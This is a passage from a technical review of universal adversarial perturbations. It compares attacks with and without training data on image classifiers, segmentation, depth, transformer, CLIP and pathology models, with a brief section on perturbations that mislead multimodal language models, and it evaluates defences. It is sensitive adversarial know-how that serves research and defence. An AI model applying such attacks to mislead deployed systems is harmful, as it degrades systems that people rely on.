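PSP-UAP beats SGA-UAP with four of the five surrogate models, including by 8.6 points with ResNet-152, but trails it by 1.7 points with GoogLeNet. When VGG-16 is the surrogate, most of PSP-UAP's advantage comes from one very different target, ResNet-152, where it changed 74.1% of labels and SGA-UAP changed 49.0%. SGA-UAP did slightly better on VGG-19, which is closely related to VGG-16. One would expect this pattern if SGA-UAP's perturbation relied more on features that only the VGG family shares.

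### Missing data or added transformations?

The other columns of the table don't support the conclusion that an attacker with a hidden target is better off without training images. TRM-UAP also works without them, and its average is 4 points below SGA-UAP's.

AT-UAP is a closer test because it has versions with and without training images. Training images improved its average transfer rate by only 1 point, compared with 7 points in white-box attacks. But the effect varied widely with the surrogate. The images raised the transfer rate by 12 points when the surrogate was ResNet-152 and lowered it by 11 points when it was AlexNet. Overfitting to the surrogate is a plausible reason for the drop with AlexNet, but it clearly isn't a general result of having data.

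Unlike SGA-UAP, PSP-UAP also rotates, rescales or shuffles its stand-in images at every step, which matters for transfer. Lee and colleagues took these transformations from attacks on single images, where they are used to improve transfer.

A similar change helped the jigsaw attack by Zhang and colleagues. They used VGG-16 as the surrogate and randomly resized the perturbation to between 112 and 336 pixels during the optimisation. The average fooling rate on four other networks rose from 52.1% to 57.1%, while the rate on VGG-16 fell from 89.5% to 86.2%. The attacker had the same data in both cases, so the resizing alone improved transfer.

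The transformations therefore explain PSP-UAP's lead better than the lack of data does, although its over-firing objective may also contribute. Applying the same transformations to SGA-UAP's photographs would settle the question, since those photographs have the recognisable content that the transformations seem to need.

### Surrogates trained on other images

The surrogates and targets in these comparisons were all trained on ImageNet, so the comparisons can't show what happens when the attacker has no access to the target's training data, even indirectly through a surrogate trained on it.

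Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that nearly all published transfer attacks share this flaw. They collected about 2 million images from Flickr and Google for the ImageNet class labels, then trained surrogates on small subsets with up to 25 classes and roughly 1,000 images per class. They used groups of these surrogates to train a generator of universal perturbations, and tested the perturbations on three ImageNet models. The table compares the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop when the surrogates were ordinary ImageNet models.

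| Surrogates | Collected images, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 points | 57.8 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 points | 67.5 points |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1 points | 71.9 points |

Sharing the target's data and classes added 4 to 14 points. This supports the claim that earlier tests overstated transfer, but most of the effect remains without the target's training images. The cause of the difference is harder to identify because the ImageNet surrogates also had far more images and about 40 times as many classes.

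The number of surrogates and the number of classes both seem to matter. One surrogate with two classes gave a fall of 20.5 points, three such surrogates gave 33.6, and three surrogates with 24 classes gave 53.9. More classes didn't always help, though. The group in the last row of the table did slightly better with 14 classes, at 61.0 points.

Jalwana and colleagues used the class labels to collect their images, and they measured success on six classes that the surrogates had learned. Their attacker did not have the training set but knew some of the classes the target could recognise.

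### A handful of images and no queries

Some attackers have neither the target model's weights nor a large dataset, and can't query the model. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) gave such an attacker at most 20 images from two classes. The attack makes a separate perturbation for each photograph, so it isn't universal.

An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images memorises them and is nearly useless as a surrogate. Li and colleagues instead trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then draws a new one from the compressed version. They picked one photograph from each class as its prototype and trained the network to redraw every image as the prototype of its class:

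Loss = average of ‖output for x − prototype of x's class‖².

If the two classes are cats and trucks, the network must turn every cat photograph into the same picture of a cat, the cat prototype. It can do this only if it learns to tell the classes apart, and each target picture gives it thousands of pixel values to match instead of a single label. The attacker then changes a cat photograph so that the output moves away from the cat prototype and towards the truck prototype. A further step enlarges the resulting change in the network's middle layers.

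In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary classifier on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, as a surrogate for the target model. They attacked only the surrogate's first layer. A network can learn simple early features from few images, so the surrogate's early layers resemble the target's much more than its later layers do. The attack alters a photograph so that its early features move towards those of a photograph from another class.

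The surrogate's first layer still differs somewhat from the target's. Sun and colleagues handle this by treating an error in the weights as a change in the image. If the surrogate's first-layer weights are W and the target's are W + WA, then

(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax).

The attacker doesn't know A, so the program repeatedly searches for the small change to the image that most weakens the attack, then adjusts the perturbation to better withstand that change.

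Both papers report accuracy after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Their main tests used a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 2.5 times the usual 10.

| Surrogate | Images used to train it | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: ordinary classifier | 20 | 87.6% | 81.3% |
| Li and colleagues: auto-encoder with 20 sets of prototypes | 20 | 87.6% | 31.3% |
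| Li and colleagues: ImageNet classifier | 1.2 million | 87.6% | 36.3% |
| Sun and colleagues: whole classifier | 1,000 | 67.0% | 50.3% |
| Sun and colleagues: first layer only | 1,000 | 67.0% | 26.7% |
| Sun and colleagues: first layer, with correction | 1,000 | 67.0% | 17.4% |
| Sun and colleagues: ImageNet classifier | 1.2 million | 67.0% | 14.3% |
| Sun and colleagues: ImageNet classifier, varied inputs | 1.2 million | 67.0% | 9.7% |

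With 20 images, the auto-encoder beat a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet by 5 points. But Li and colleagues gave the auto-encoder the extra step that enlarges changes in the network's middle layers, and used only a plain gradient attack with the ImageNet surrogate. The order also reversed when they lowered the budget to 0.08, where the auto-encoder left 43.1% accuracy and the ImageNet surrogate left 39.2%. The lower budget weakened the auto-encoder's attack by 12 points and the ImageNet surrogate's by only 3, so the ImageNet surrogate would probably be far ahead at the usual budget of about 0.04.

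The same thing happened with a commercial service for recognising celebrities. At a budget of 0.1, attacks made with auto-encoders trained on ten face images cut its accuracy from 100% to 15.4%, close to the 14.3% reached with a surrogate trained on millions of faces. At 0.08, the auto-encoders cut accuracy to 33.7% and the surrogate cut it to 21.9%.

Sun and colleagues emphasise that an attacker with one image per class comes within about 3 points of one with the full training set when both surrogates use the same standard gradient attack. The full-data surrogate did better with an attack that randomly rescales and pads the image at each step. This lowered the target model's accuracy to 9.7%, from 14.3% under the standard attack, and widened the gap between the best results to 7.6 points. The improvement is further evidence that transformations like PSP-UAP's also help attackers who have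 data.

The target's accuracy under attack fell steadily as the surrogate was trained on more images. It was 39.4% with two images, 29.9% with ten, 23.2% with 100 and 14.2% with 10,000, where the attack matched the standard one with the full dataset. The surrogate's images don't have to be close to the target's training images. An attack using a surrogate trained on STL-10, a ten-class dataset, reduced accuracy to 16.0%, although that surrogate was a larger network and STL-10's images originally came from ImageNet.

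The small surrogate worked better against models hardened by training on adversarial images. It reduced the accuracy of two such models to 29.1% and 26.1%, while the full-data surrogate reduced it to 48.1% and 38.2%. Sun and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps hardening changes the later layers more than the early ones, so an ordinary ImageNet surrogate no longer resembles the target in the layers its attack relies on.

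Sun and colleagues also compare the 17.4% accuracy left after their attack with 29.3% for the auto-encoders, but they took the second figure from the earlier paper, which used easier test images. Before the attacks, the target models scored about 87% on those images and 67% on the new ones. The newer attack left about 26% of the starting accuracy and the older one 34%, so the newer attack is still stronger, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures.

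### Checkerboards

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested a much simpler attack that added a fixed checkerboard to every image, without a surrogate model, training images or optimisation. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, it cut the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks to 25.3%. Accuracy was 35.9% with horizontal stripes, 32.3% with vertical stripes and 67.3% with random noise. Removing fine detail from the photograph as well, while keeping the total change within the budget, lowered accuracy with the checkerboard to 20.8%.

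The checkerboard beats both the auto-encoders and the ImageNet surrogate in the test by Li and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues used as their benchmark. Knowledge of the data may still help against a hidden model, because the test's budget of 0.1 is large enough for crude patterns to work. Li and colleagues mention visible artefacts in their images at that level. Accuracy also varied greatly between models, from 2.3% on MobileNet v2 to 50.5% on SENet. Because the test measured accuracy, the 25.3% figure doesn't mean a fooling rate of 74.7%.

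Having a surrogate helps at the usual budget. PD-UA's unoptimised circles changed 43.7% of VGG-16's labels, while PSP-UAP changed 94.6% with a perturbation computed on VGG-19 and 78.4% with one computed on GoogLeNet.

### Learning from the model's answers

Many hidden models answer queries, and an attacker can use the answers to train a surrogate, often called a substitute model. DaST, a method from 2020, does this without real images. Methods of this type usually repeat four steps:

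1. A generator network turns random numbers into an image.
2. The attacker sends the image to the target and records the answer.
3. The substitute trains to give the same answer.
4. The generator trains to make images on which the substitute and the target disagree.

The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the finished substitute and uses the result against the target.

The fourth step, improving the generator, can take a very large number of queries. The attacker needs to know how the target's output would change if the image changed slightly, but can't compute this without the weights. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) explains that some methods estimate it by sending many slightly altered images. Altering each entry of a 32 by 32 colour image separately, for example, would take 3,072 queries for one image. Another approach trains several substitutes and rewards the generator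 for images on which their outputs differ, which the attacker can calculate without the target. The 2025 paper's method, MetaDFME, is designed to limit how much the generator's images drift during training, because that drift makes the substitute unstable.

To use these methods, an attacker must know how many classes the target has, since the substitute needs an output for each, but doesn't need to know their names. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, assume that the attacker also knows the names. The attacker puts each name into a prompt such as "a photo of a church" and gives it to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. The attacker first trains the substitute on 200,000 of these images, using the names in the prompts as labels, then sends some of the images to the target, once each, and retrains the substitute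 on the target's outputs.

Shi and colleagues compared this with earlier methods on CIFAR-10. Every method had 150,000 queries, and the target returned only its top label. Each image got its own perturbation, with a budget of 8/255, and an attack succeeded if it changed a label that had been correct.

| Method | What the attacker knows about the classes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DaST (2020) | Number of classes | 11.9% |
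| DFME (2021) | Number of classes | 19.5% |
| TEBA (2022) | Number of classes | 55.4% |
| Shi and colleagues (2025) | Names of the classes | 70.8% |

Older methods score low partly because of the test's rules. DFME was designed for targets that return confidences, and methods of its kind often use millions of queries. TEBA's result shows that using queries better can make a large difference, even without the class names.

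In the newest method, most of the substitute's accuracy came from the class names. Its CIFAR-10 substitute had an accuracy of 80.6% before the first query and 87.9% after 200,000, compared with about 93% for the target. On a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, a substitute reached 73.6% accuracy after 30 queries. However, Stable Diffusion's pictures, like those of other text-to-image generators, are closer to a proxy dataset than to noise.

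In the same paper, Shi and colleagues also report that the success rate rose from 68.8% with 10,000 queries to 99.3% with 200,000, but their main comparison gives only 70.8% with 150,000. Either the rate jumped between 150,000 and 200,000 queries or the two experiments used different settings, so the 99.3% is a poor guide to what an attacker should expect.

A more accurate substitute doesn't always produce better attacks. During the first stage of training, the attacks' success rate rose quickly for about five passes through the synthetic pictures, then declined even as the substitute's accuracy kept improving. Shi and colleagues advise attackers to stop training early. The decline resembles the general problem with surrogates, since the substitute may learn features that help it classify its own training pictures but that the target doesn't share.

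*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) also uses generated images, and its attacks copy a model with 10,000 queries about as well as methods that use millions. That comparison measures how well the substitute imitates the target, not how often perturbations transfer. The paper's attacks also beat earlier ones when the attacker had the original training data or images from the same field, while assuming less about the information in the target's outputs.

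## Do the findings hold for other tasks and newer models?

Most tests of universal perturbations use convolutional networks that give each photograph one label. Other networks label every pixel, estimate distances or match pictures with text, and many newer ones hardly use convolutions. Knowledge of the training data often helps attackers fool these models too, but less reliably. In a few cases, attacks that used real images did worse than those that used random noise.

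### A fooling rate for other tasks

A network that estimates distances has no label to change, so the ordinary fooling rate doesn't apply to it. In 2018, Mopuri and colleagues proposed a generalised fooling rate:

GFR = ( R − M(output with δ, output without δ) ) / R

Here M is any score of agreement between two outputs, and R is its highest possible value. For a classifier, M is the percentage of images that keep their predicted label and R is 100, which gives the ordinary fooling rate. As before, the calculation does not use the true answer.

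They first used it for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as "person" or "bus". The usual score is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both outputs assign to the class by the number that at least one output assigns to it, then averages over the classes. If each output marks 100 pixels as "bus" and they share 50, the class scores 50/150, or 33%. The generalised fooling rate would be 67%, although half of the bus pixels kept their label, so these rates aren't comparable with fooling rates for classifiers.

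The over-firing attack GD-UAP needed no changes for this task. Mopuri and colleagues ran it on four segmentation networks trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs:

| Input to the attack | FCN-Alex | FCN-8s-VGG | DL-VGG | DL-RN101 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random perturbation) | 14.29% | 9.24% | 10.66% | 8.8% | 10.7% |
| No data | 80.15% | 49.42% | 55.90% | 37.06% | 55.6% |
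| Range prior | 86.57% | 55.04% | 58.96% | 35.6% | 59.0% |
| All training images | 85.96% | 61.15% | 44.82% | 58.62% | 62.6% |
| Images with less background | 89.61% | 67.19% | 66.68% | 56.61% | 70.0% |

The paper's claim that performance "monotonically increases" as the attacker gains knowledge is true of the averages, but FCN-8s-VGG is the only network with a gain at every step. On DL-RN101, the range prior (noise with the right brightness) did slightly worse than no data. On DL-VGG, the full training set did 11 points worse than no data and 14 points worse than the range prior.

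Mopuri and colleagues attribute the attack's limited effect on the score to background pixels. In the 10,582 training images from the 2012 edition of Pascal VOC, 65.4% of the pixels belong to no named object, so a perturbation computed on these images mostly disrupts background features. The score weights all 21 classes equally, and background is only one of them, so the attack mainly affects one twenty-first of the score.

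To fix this, they kept only the 2,833 images in which background covers less than half of the picture. This raised the rate on DL-VGG by 22 points, with about a quarter as many images. The rate also rose on both FCN networks, but fell by 2 points on DL-RN101.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. FCN-8s-VGG is also built on VGG-16 and was trained on similar photographs, yet using the full training set raised its rate by 12 points compared with using no data. The experiments don't show what made DL-VGG more sensitive to the imbalance.

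### Depth estimation

Mopuri and colleagues also attacked Monodepth, a network that estimates the distance of every pixel in a street scene. They gave the attack 10,000 training images from KITTI, a collection of pictures taken from a moving car. The results for the version built on ResNet-50 depend on the measure:

| Measure | No attack | No data | Range prior | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
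| Generalised fooling rate, from the share of pixels within the limit | – | 21.3% | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| Pixels within the limit, compared with true depth | 82.9% | 68.8% | 46.0% | 70.8% |
| Average relative error | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.319 | 0.380 |
| Squared relative error | 1.148 | 1.810 | 3.292 | 10.278 |
| Root-mean-square error | 5.549 | 6.603 | 9.064 | 10.976 |
| Root-mean-square error of log depth | 0.230 | 0.352 | 0.640 | 0.402 |

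The first two rows are based on the number of pixels whose estimated depth is within a set limit. In the standard version of this measure, the estimate must differ from the reference depth by a factor of less than 1.25. By this measure, range-prior noise did about twice as much damage as real images. Real images did more damage in terms of average relative error, squared relative error and root-mean-square error, and their effect on squared relative error was three times as large.

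An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten pixels all show objects 10 metres away, and the network estimates them correctly. One perturbation lowers eight of the estimates to 4 metres, and another raises a single estimate to 60 metres. The first leaves 20% of the pixels within the limit and the second leaves 90%, so the first looks much stronger. But the root-mean-square error is higher for the second, at 15.8 metres compared with 5.4. Taking logarithms of the distances reduces the effect of the one large error, and the first perturbation then has the higher error again, at 0.82 compared with 0.57.

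Mopuri and colleagues found much the same pattern in the depth maps. Compared with range-prior noise, real images produced a perturbation that changed fewer pixels but by larger amounts, and it often made the network miss nearby objects completely. They conclude that real images give the stronger attack by the error measures, which is fair but doesn't support the claim of steady improvement. Real images did better on three of the table's five measures based on true depth, and noise did better on the other two. On the VGG version of Monodepth, the generalised fooling rates were almost level, at 22.7% for noise and 21.3% for real images.

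The over-firing objective rewards large activations regardless of the task. More realistic input can make the disturbance stronger without aiming it at the errors that a particular metric measures.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers. They cut the picture into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Their layers then mix the tokens through attention, which calculates how much each token affects every other token.

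Lee and colleagues tested their data-free attack, PSP-UAP, on a transformer, DeiT3, and on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. They ran the earlier attack TRM-UAP on both for comparison:

| Perturbation computed on | Attack | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Average of five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | TRM-UAP | 40.71% | 10.10% | 34.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B | PSP-UAP | 86.57% | 13.94% | 59.49% |
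| DeiT3 | TRM-UAP | 14.18% | 6.73% | 36.01% |
| DeiT3 | PSP-UAP | 19.98% | 9.54% | 43.05% |

PSP-UAP's rate on ConvNeXt-B is close to its average on older networks, so a newer design doesn't by itself defeat the attack. The attack practically failed on DeiT3, where its rate of 9.54% is no higher than random noise achieves on some older networks. A perturbation computed on ConvNeXt-B worked better against DeiT3, at 13.94%, than the one computed on DeiT3 itself. Yet the DeiT3 perturbation changed 43% of labels on the five older networks, so the search had found a pattern that disrupts convolutional networks but not DeiT3.

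Lee and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' convolutional design. GD-UAP and its successors enlarge the activations of convolutional layers. A standard vision transformer has only one such layer, which turns image patches into tokens, so an attack that measures only convolutions would miss all the later layers.

Measuring the later layers wouldn't necessarily help, because transformers repeatedly rescale their activations. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The lists (1, 2, 6) and (2, 4, 12) both become (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), so doubling every activation doesn't change the input to the next attention step. The attention weights for each token also add up to one, so a perturbation can redirect attention but can't increase the total. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, though, since ConvNeXt uses it too.

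Lee and colleagues suggest that the weakness is inherent in universal attacks, whether or not they use data. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) makes a narrower claim, citing recent studies in which perturbations designed for convolutional networks had limited effect on transformers. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because attacks with other objectives work on transformers.

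In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) made a separate perturbation for each image, using no labels and a budget of only 2/255. On the transformer ViT-B/16, pushing the network's final features away from their original values succeeded on 97.9% of images, disrupting the attention pattern alone succeeded on 86.4%, and doing both succeeded on 98.4%.

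Universal perturbations can also work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked seven transformers that analyse microscope images of tissue. They optimised the perturbation to lower the cosine similarity between an image's features with and without it, much like the cosine loss that worked well on ImageNet networks. One perturbation computed on the model UNI2-h lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on that model to 12.27%, about the same as random guessing among nine tissue types. The perturbation budget was 20 on the 0 to 255 scale, twice the usual, but random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

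### Protecting pictures from AI editing

A universal perturbation can also protect photographs from unwanted edits. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* describes one that people can add to any photograph before publishing it. If someone later uses an image generator such as Stable Diffusion to edit the photograph, the generator responds to the perturbation instead of the real content.

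The method picks a target, such as a tiger, and generates one picture of it with Stable Diffusion. It then adjusts the perturbation δ using two losses, both computed on the output of the generator's cross-attention, the step that combines the picture with the text prompt. The injection loss makes the output for a perturbed image resemble the output for the tiger. The suppression loss pushes the output for each perturbed image away from the output for the original.

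The full version trains on 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION, a huge collection gathered from the web. The data-free version uses jigsaw images like TRM-UAP's. It also drops the suppression loss, which is meant to erase real content, because jigsaws have none.

Comparing these two versions would therefore mix the effect of the images with that of the second loss. The paper separates the two effects with a third version, which uses real images and only the injection loss. The next table gives two measures of how much the edited result differs from what the generator would have produced without protection. A higher perceptual distance and a lower structural similarity indicate stronger protection. The attack had access to Stable Diffusion 1.5, while InstructPix2Pix was a hidden target.

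| Images | Losses | Distance, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Similarity, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Distance, InstructPix2Pix | Similarity, InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaws | Injection | 0.557 | 0.378 | 0.464 | 0.474 |
| Real | Injection | 0.585 | 0.367 | 0.514 | 0.433 |
| Real | Injection and suppression | 0.606 | 0.332 | 0.527 | 0.418 |

On the hidden model, real images account for more than 70% of the total improvement by either measure. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they account for 57% of the gain in distance but only 24% of the gain in similarity. Real images help in every case, but how much they help again depends on the measure. (The paper also tests Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, but its tables give conflicting figures for the jigsaw version on those models.)

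The objective mattered more than the choice of images. The paper adapted three earlier protection methods to make universal perturbations and trained them on the same 10,000 real pictures. They reached perceptual distances of 0.452 to 0.548 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the new objective reached 0.557 with jigsaws.

Protection was weaker on Stable Diffusion 3, which is built on a transformer. The full version still beat the three adapted methods, but its perceptual distance fell to 0.467.

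### Models trained on web-scale or private images

CLIP networks learn to match pictures with text from very large collections of captioned web images, which few attackers could assemble. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) instead used ordinary photographs to compute perturbations on publicly available CLIP models. They then used these perturbations to attack nine other CLIP models whose weights they treated as hidden.

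They measured success as the relative fall in accuracy, so a drop from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The perturbation budget was 12/255. The table gives the average success over eight classification datasets for their attack and for C-PGC, an earlier attack on CLIP.

| Attack | Surrogate | Images used | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC | One convolutional CLIP model | Flickr | 24.3% |
| C-PGC | One convolutional CLIP model | COCO | 24.2% |
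| C-PGC | One transformer CLIP model | Flickr | 51.6% |
| C-PGC | One transformer CLIP model | COCO | 50.0% |
| X-Transfer | 16 CLIP models | ImageNet | 69.2% |

Switching C-PGC's photographs from Flickr to COCO changed its success rate by less than 2 percentage points. Changing its surrogate from a convolutional network to a transformer doubled the rate. X-Transfer's success rate rose from 48.4% for a basic version with one surrogate to 75.6% with a pool of 64. Huang and colleagues report that X-Transfer's success doesn't depend on which dataset the attacker uses, and conclude that the surrogates matter most.

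They found that convolutional surrogates did poorly against transformers, while transformer surrogates could still fool convolutional targets. Lee and colleagues' results with DeiT3 and ConvNeXt-B have the same asymmetry.

Perturbations from GD-UAP and TRM-UAP, which were designed for ordinary classifiers, had average success rates of 35% to 42% against the hidden CLIP models. These were higher than the rates for C-PGC with a convolutional surrogate. Success rates were much higher on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures (63% to 73%), than on ImageNet (18% to 27%).

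CLIP can also be the surrogate in attacks on other models. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses it with a public dataset that differs from the target's training data. According to the paper, a dataset's peculiarities have more influence when the dataset is smaller, and the attack includes a separate component to counter this.

Pathology models are harder for the attacker because they learn from millions of tissue slides that hospitals rarely share. Wang and colleagues computed their perturbation on 900 patches from a public collection of colorectal tissue, 100 for each tissue type. Using 1,800, 2,700 or all 100,000 patches made no significant difference. The perturbation also worked on models whose weights the team hadn't used to compute it, lowering accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% on Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% on Prov-GigaPath.

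The type of tissue mattered more than the number of patches. When Wang and colleagues added the same perturbation to images of six other kinds of tumour, accuracy fell by only about 20%. For those tumour classifiers, the colorectal patches were a proxy dataset, and apparently a rather poor one. But the experiment didn't include a perturbation computed on the tumour images themselves, so part of the difference could come from the new task.

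Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows more about the image. A perturbation computed for individual patches cut accuracy on those patches to zero but left it at 95% on others. One computed for a single tissue type cut accuracy on new patches of that type to 29.80%, so it was less effective than the universal perturbation, which cut accuracy to 12.27% across all types. These narrower attacks pushed the model away from the correct label instead of disrupting features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. It does suggest that knowing the class helps little if the attack fits its examples too closely.

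In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) attacked seven language models that accept several pictures at once. They used two universal perturbations, each added to one of the user's pictures. Their surrogate was a public model, Mantis-CLIP, and they used 17,000 examples from Mantis-Instruct, a dataset from the same project. The attack made the models answer incorrectly 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks.

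Ishmam and colleagues didn't vary the images, so the value of the Mantis data to the attacker is unclear. If it gave a large advantage against related models, one would expect a higher share of wrong answers within the Mantis family. The average was 72% for the three Mantis models and 79% for the four others. This is only weak evidence against a large advantage, because the models may have got some of those questions wrong without the attack.

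### Text

A universal attack on a text classifier uses a trigger, a short string of words that changes the predicted class when placed before almost any sentence. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) compared triggers computed with and without real sentences on a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

When the attacker has no data, the attack first makes class impressions out of words. It starts with "the the the" and repeatedly swaps in words that raise the network's confidence in a chosen class. For the positive class, this produced strings of words such as "captivating", "artistry" and "passion". The attack then searches in the same way for three words that change the network's prediction when placed before these impressions.

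| Direction of the attack | Accuracy before | With 900 real sentences | With 300 class impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Negative to positive | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |

Real sentences barely improved the attack. For the first direction, it found the trigger "worthless endurance useless" with them and the nearly identical "useless endurance useless" without them.

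In image attacks, class impressions trailed real photographs by an average of 13 points with a similar generator. Text may be easier to attack without real data because single words reveal so much about sentiment. A search through the model's weights can find those words directly, and the attacker can insert them whole instead of keeping changes within a small perturbation budget. The data-free trigger also lowered the accuracy of a second, more advanced network from about 86% to between 32% and 35%. Both networks were small recurrent models, a type that large language models have since displaced, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

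## Does keeping the training data secret protect a model, and what else does?

Keeping the training images secret now gives a model little protection. The strongest attack without them changes about 90% of labels on five ImageNet networks, compared with 96% for the strongest attack with them. Secrecy looked like a reasonable defence in 2018 because of weaknesses in the best-known attack, published by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in 2016. Without images, that attack didn't converge on GoogLeNet, and with range-prior noise it did no better than random noise. Mopuri and colleagues also pointed out that training data is hard to obtain in practice, so an owner could hope to stop the attack by keeping the images private.

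### What secrecy removes and what it leaves

Keeping the training data secret denies the attacker real samples but little else. The attacker can still guess the data's pixel statistics, read the number of classes from the last layer and make class impressions from the weights. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* describes the weights as the model's memory and suggests that they could yield useful information about the training data for other purposes too.

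Keeping the training data secret doesn't stop an attacker from using photographs from elsewhere. Secrecy therefore helps most when no images similar to the training data are public, as may be the case with some medical scans.

Hiding the weights protects a model more than hiding the data does. The best white-box attack averages 95.9%, while the best transfer attack in the comparison by Lee and colleagues averaged 70.4%, about 25 points lower. Hiding the training images causes a drop of about 6 points. The transfer attacks also had an advantage, because their surrogates were trained on the target's own dataset.

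Hiding only some of the weights gives less reliable protection. Yan and Tian tested IntriUAP, an attack that targets each layer's most sensitive direction, using only the first quarter of each network's linear layers. The fooling rate fell from 94.0% to 81.4% on AlexNet, from 92.3% to 73.5% on VGG-19, from 93.4% to 58.0% on VGG-16 and from 60.4% to 40.7% on GoogLeNet.

### Smoothing and compressing the input

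A defender can also alter every image before the model classifies it, to try to destroy the perturbation. Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and median smoothing replaces it with the neighbourhood's median value. Bilateral smoothing averages mainly over neighbours of similar brightness, which preserves edges. JPEG compression discards some fine detail.

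These methods work best on fine patterns. Suppose a perturbation alternates between 10 and −10 from one pixel to the next. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours shrinks the pattern to a third of its strength. The same averaging would weaken a stripe 30 pixels wide with a constant value of 10 only at its edges.

Mopuri and colleagues tested such defences on GoogLeNet in 2018. The table gives the network's accuracy on clean images, followed by fooling rates for GD-UAP at three levels of knowledge and for the 2016 attack.

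| Defence | Clean accuracy | No prior | Range prior | Training images | 2016 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.5% | 35.7% | 51.2% | 61.4% | 42.6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.2% | 29.3% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 31.4% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.1% | 25.8% | 35.6% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| Median smoothing | 51.8% | 35.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 37.0% |
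| Bilateral smoothing | 60.3% | 17.1% | 21.5% | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Eight brightness levels | 63.2% | 48.7% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 69.6% |
| Four brightness levels | 45.5% | 46.7% | 56.8% | 60.5% | 65.4% |
| Rectifying network | 68.9% | 31.3% | 46.6% | 52.5% | 21.4% |

Without a defence, using training images instead of range-prior noise added 12 points. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced this advantage to 10 points, JPEG at quality 50 to 3, and bilateral smoothing to less than 1. Under both Gaussian and median smoothing, the range-prior perturbation did 3 points better than the one computed on training images.

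This suggests that much of the attack's gain from real images came from fine detail. Photographs contain textures that the network responds to, and a perturbation computed on them can disrupt those responses with equally fine patterns. Smoothing then removes much of the gain. Another possible reason is that the program blurred the range-prior noise during the attack, which may have favoured coarser patterns. The 3-point reversals are small and come from a single network, so the loss of the 12-point advantage is stronger evidence.

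The algorithm matters too. The 2016 attack also used real images, but it lost 36 points under JPEG compression at quality 75, while GD-UAP with training images lost 22.

Reducing the number of brightness levels was a much weaker defence. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 units apart. Adding 10 to a pixel moves it to the next level about 27% of the time, and the pixel then rises by 36, so the average rise is still about 10. Over thousands of pixels, much of the perturbation's effect probably survives.

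Bilateral smoothing gave the best protection, but it lowered GoogLeNet's clean accuracy by more than 9 points, and six networks lost between 10% and 18% of their original accuracy. Mopuri and colleagues consider such losses unacceptable. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, but GD-UAP still had a fooling rate of 61.4% when the attacker had training images. Combining compression with keeping the training data secret reduced that rate to 35.7%, at least for an attacker limited to the 2018 no-data method.

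### Rectifying networks

A rectifying network is meant to remove the perturbation without blurring the rest of the image. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) adds layers in front of the classifier and trains them on clean and perturbed images, leaving the classifier unchanged. A separate detector checks whether an image contains a perturbation. On GoogLeNet, the defence reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1 point.

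The defence worked well against the kind of perturbation it had trained on, lowering the 2016 attack's rate from 78.5% to 21.4%. GD-UAP with training images still had a rate of 52.5% against it. Even the no-data perturbation, which was much weaker without a defence, did better than the 2016 attack against the rectifying network.

A network of this kind learns from its training examples which patterns to remove. In an extreme case, a network trained only on diagonal stripes could learn to subtract those stripes and leave circles untouched. Over-firing and label-changing attacks can produce perturbations with different patterns, so a network that learns to remove one kind may not remove the other.

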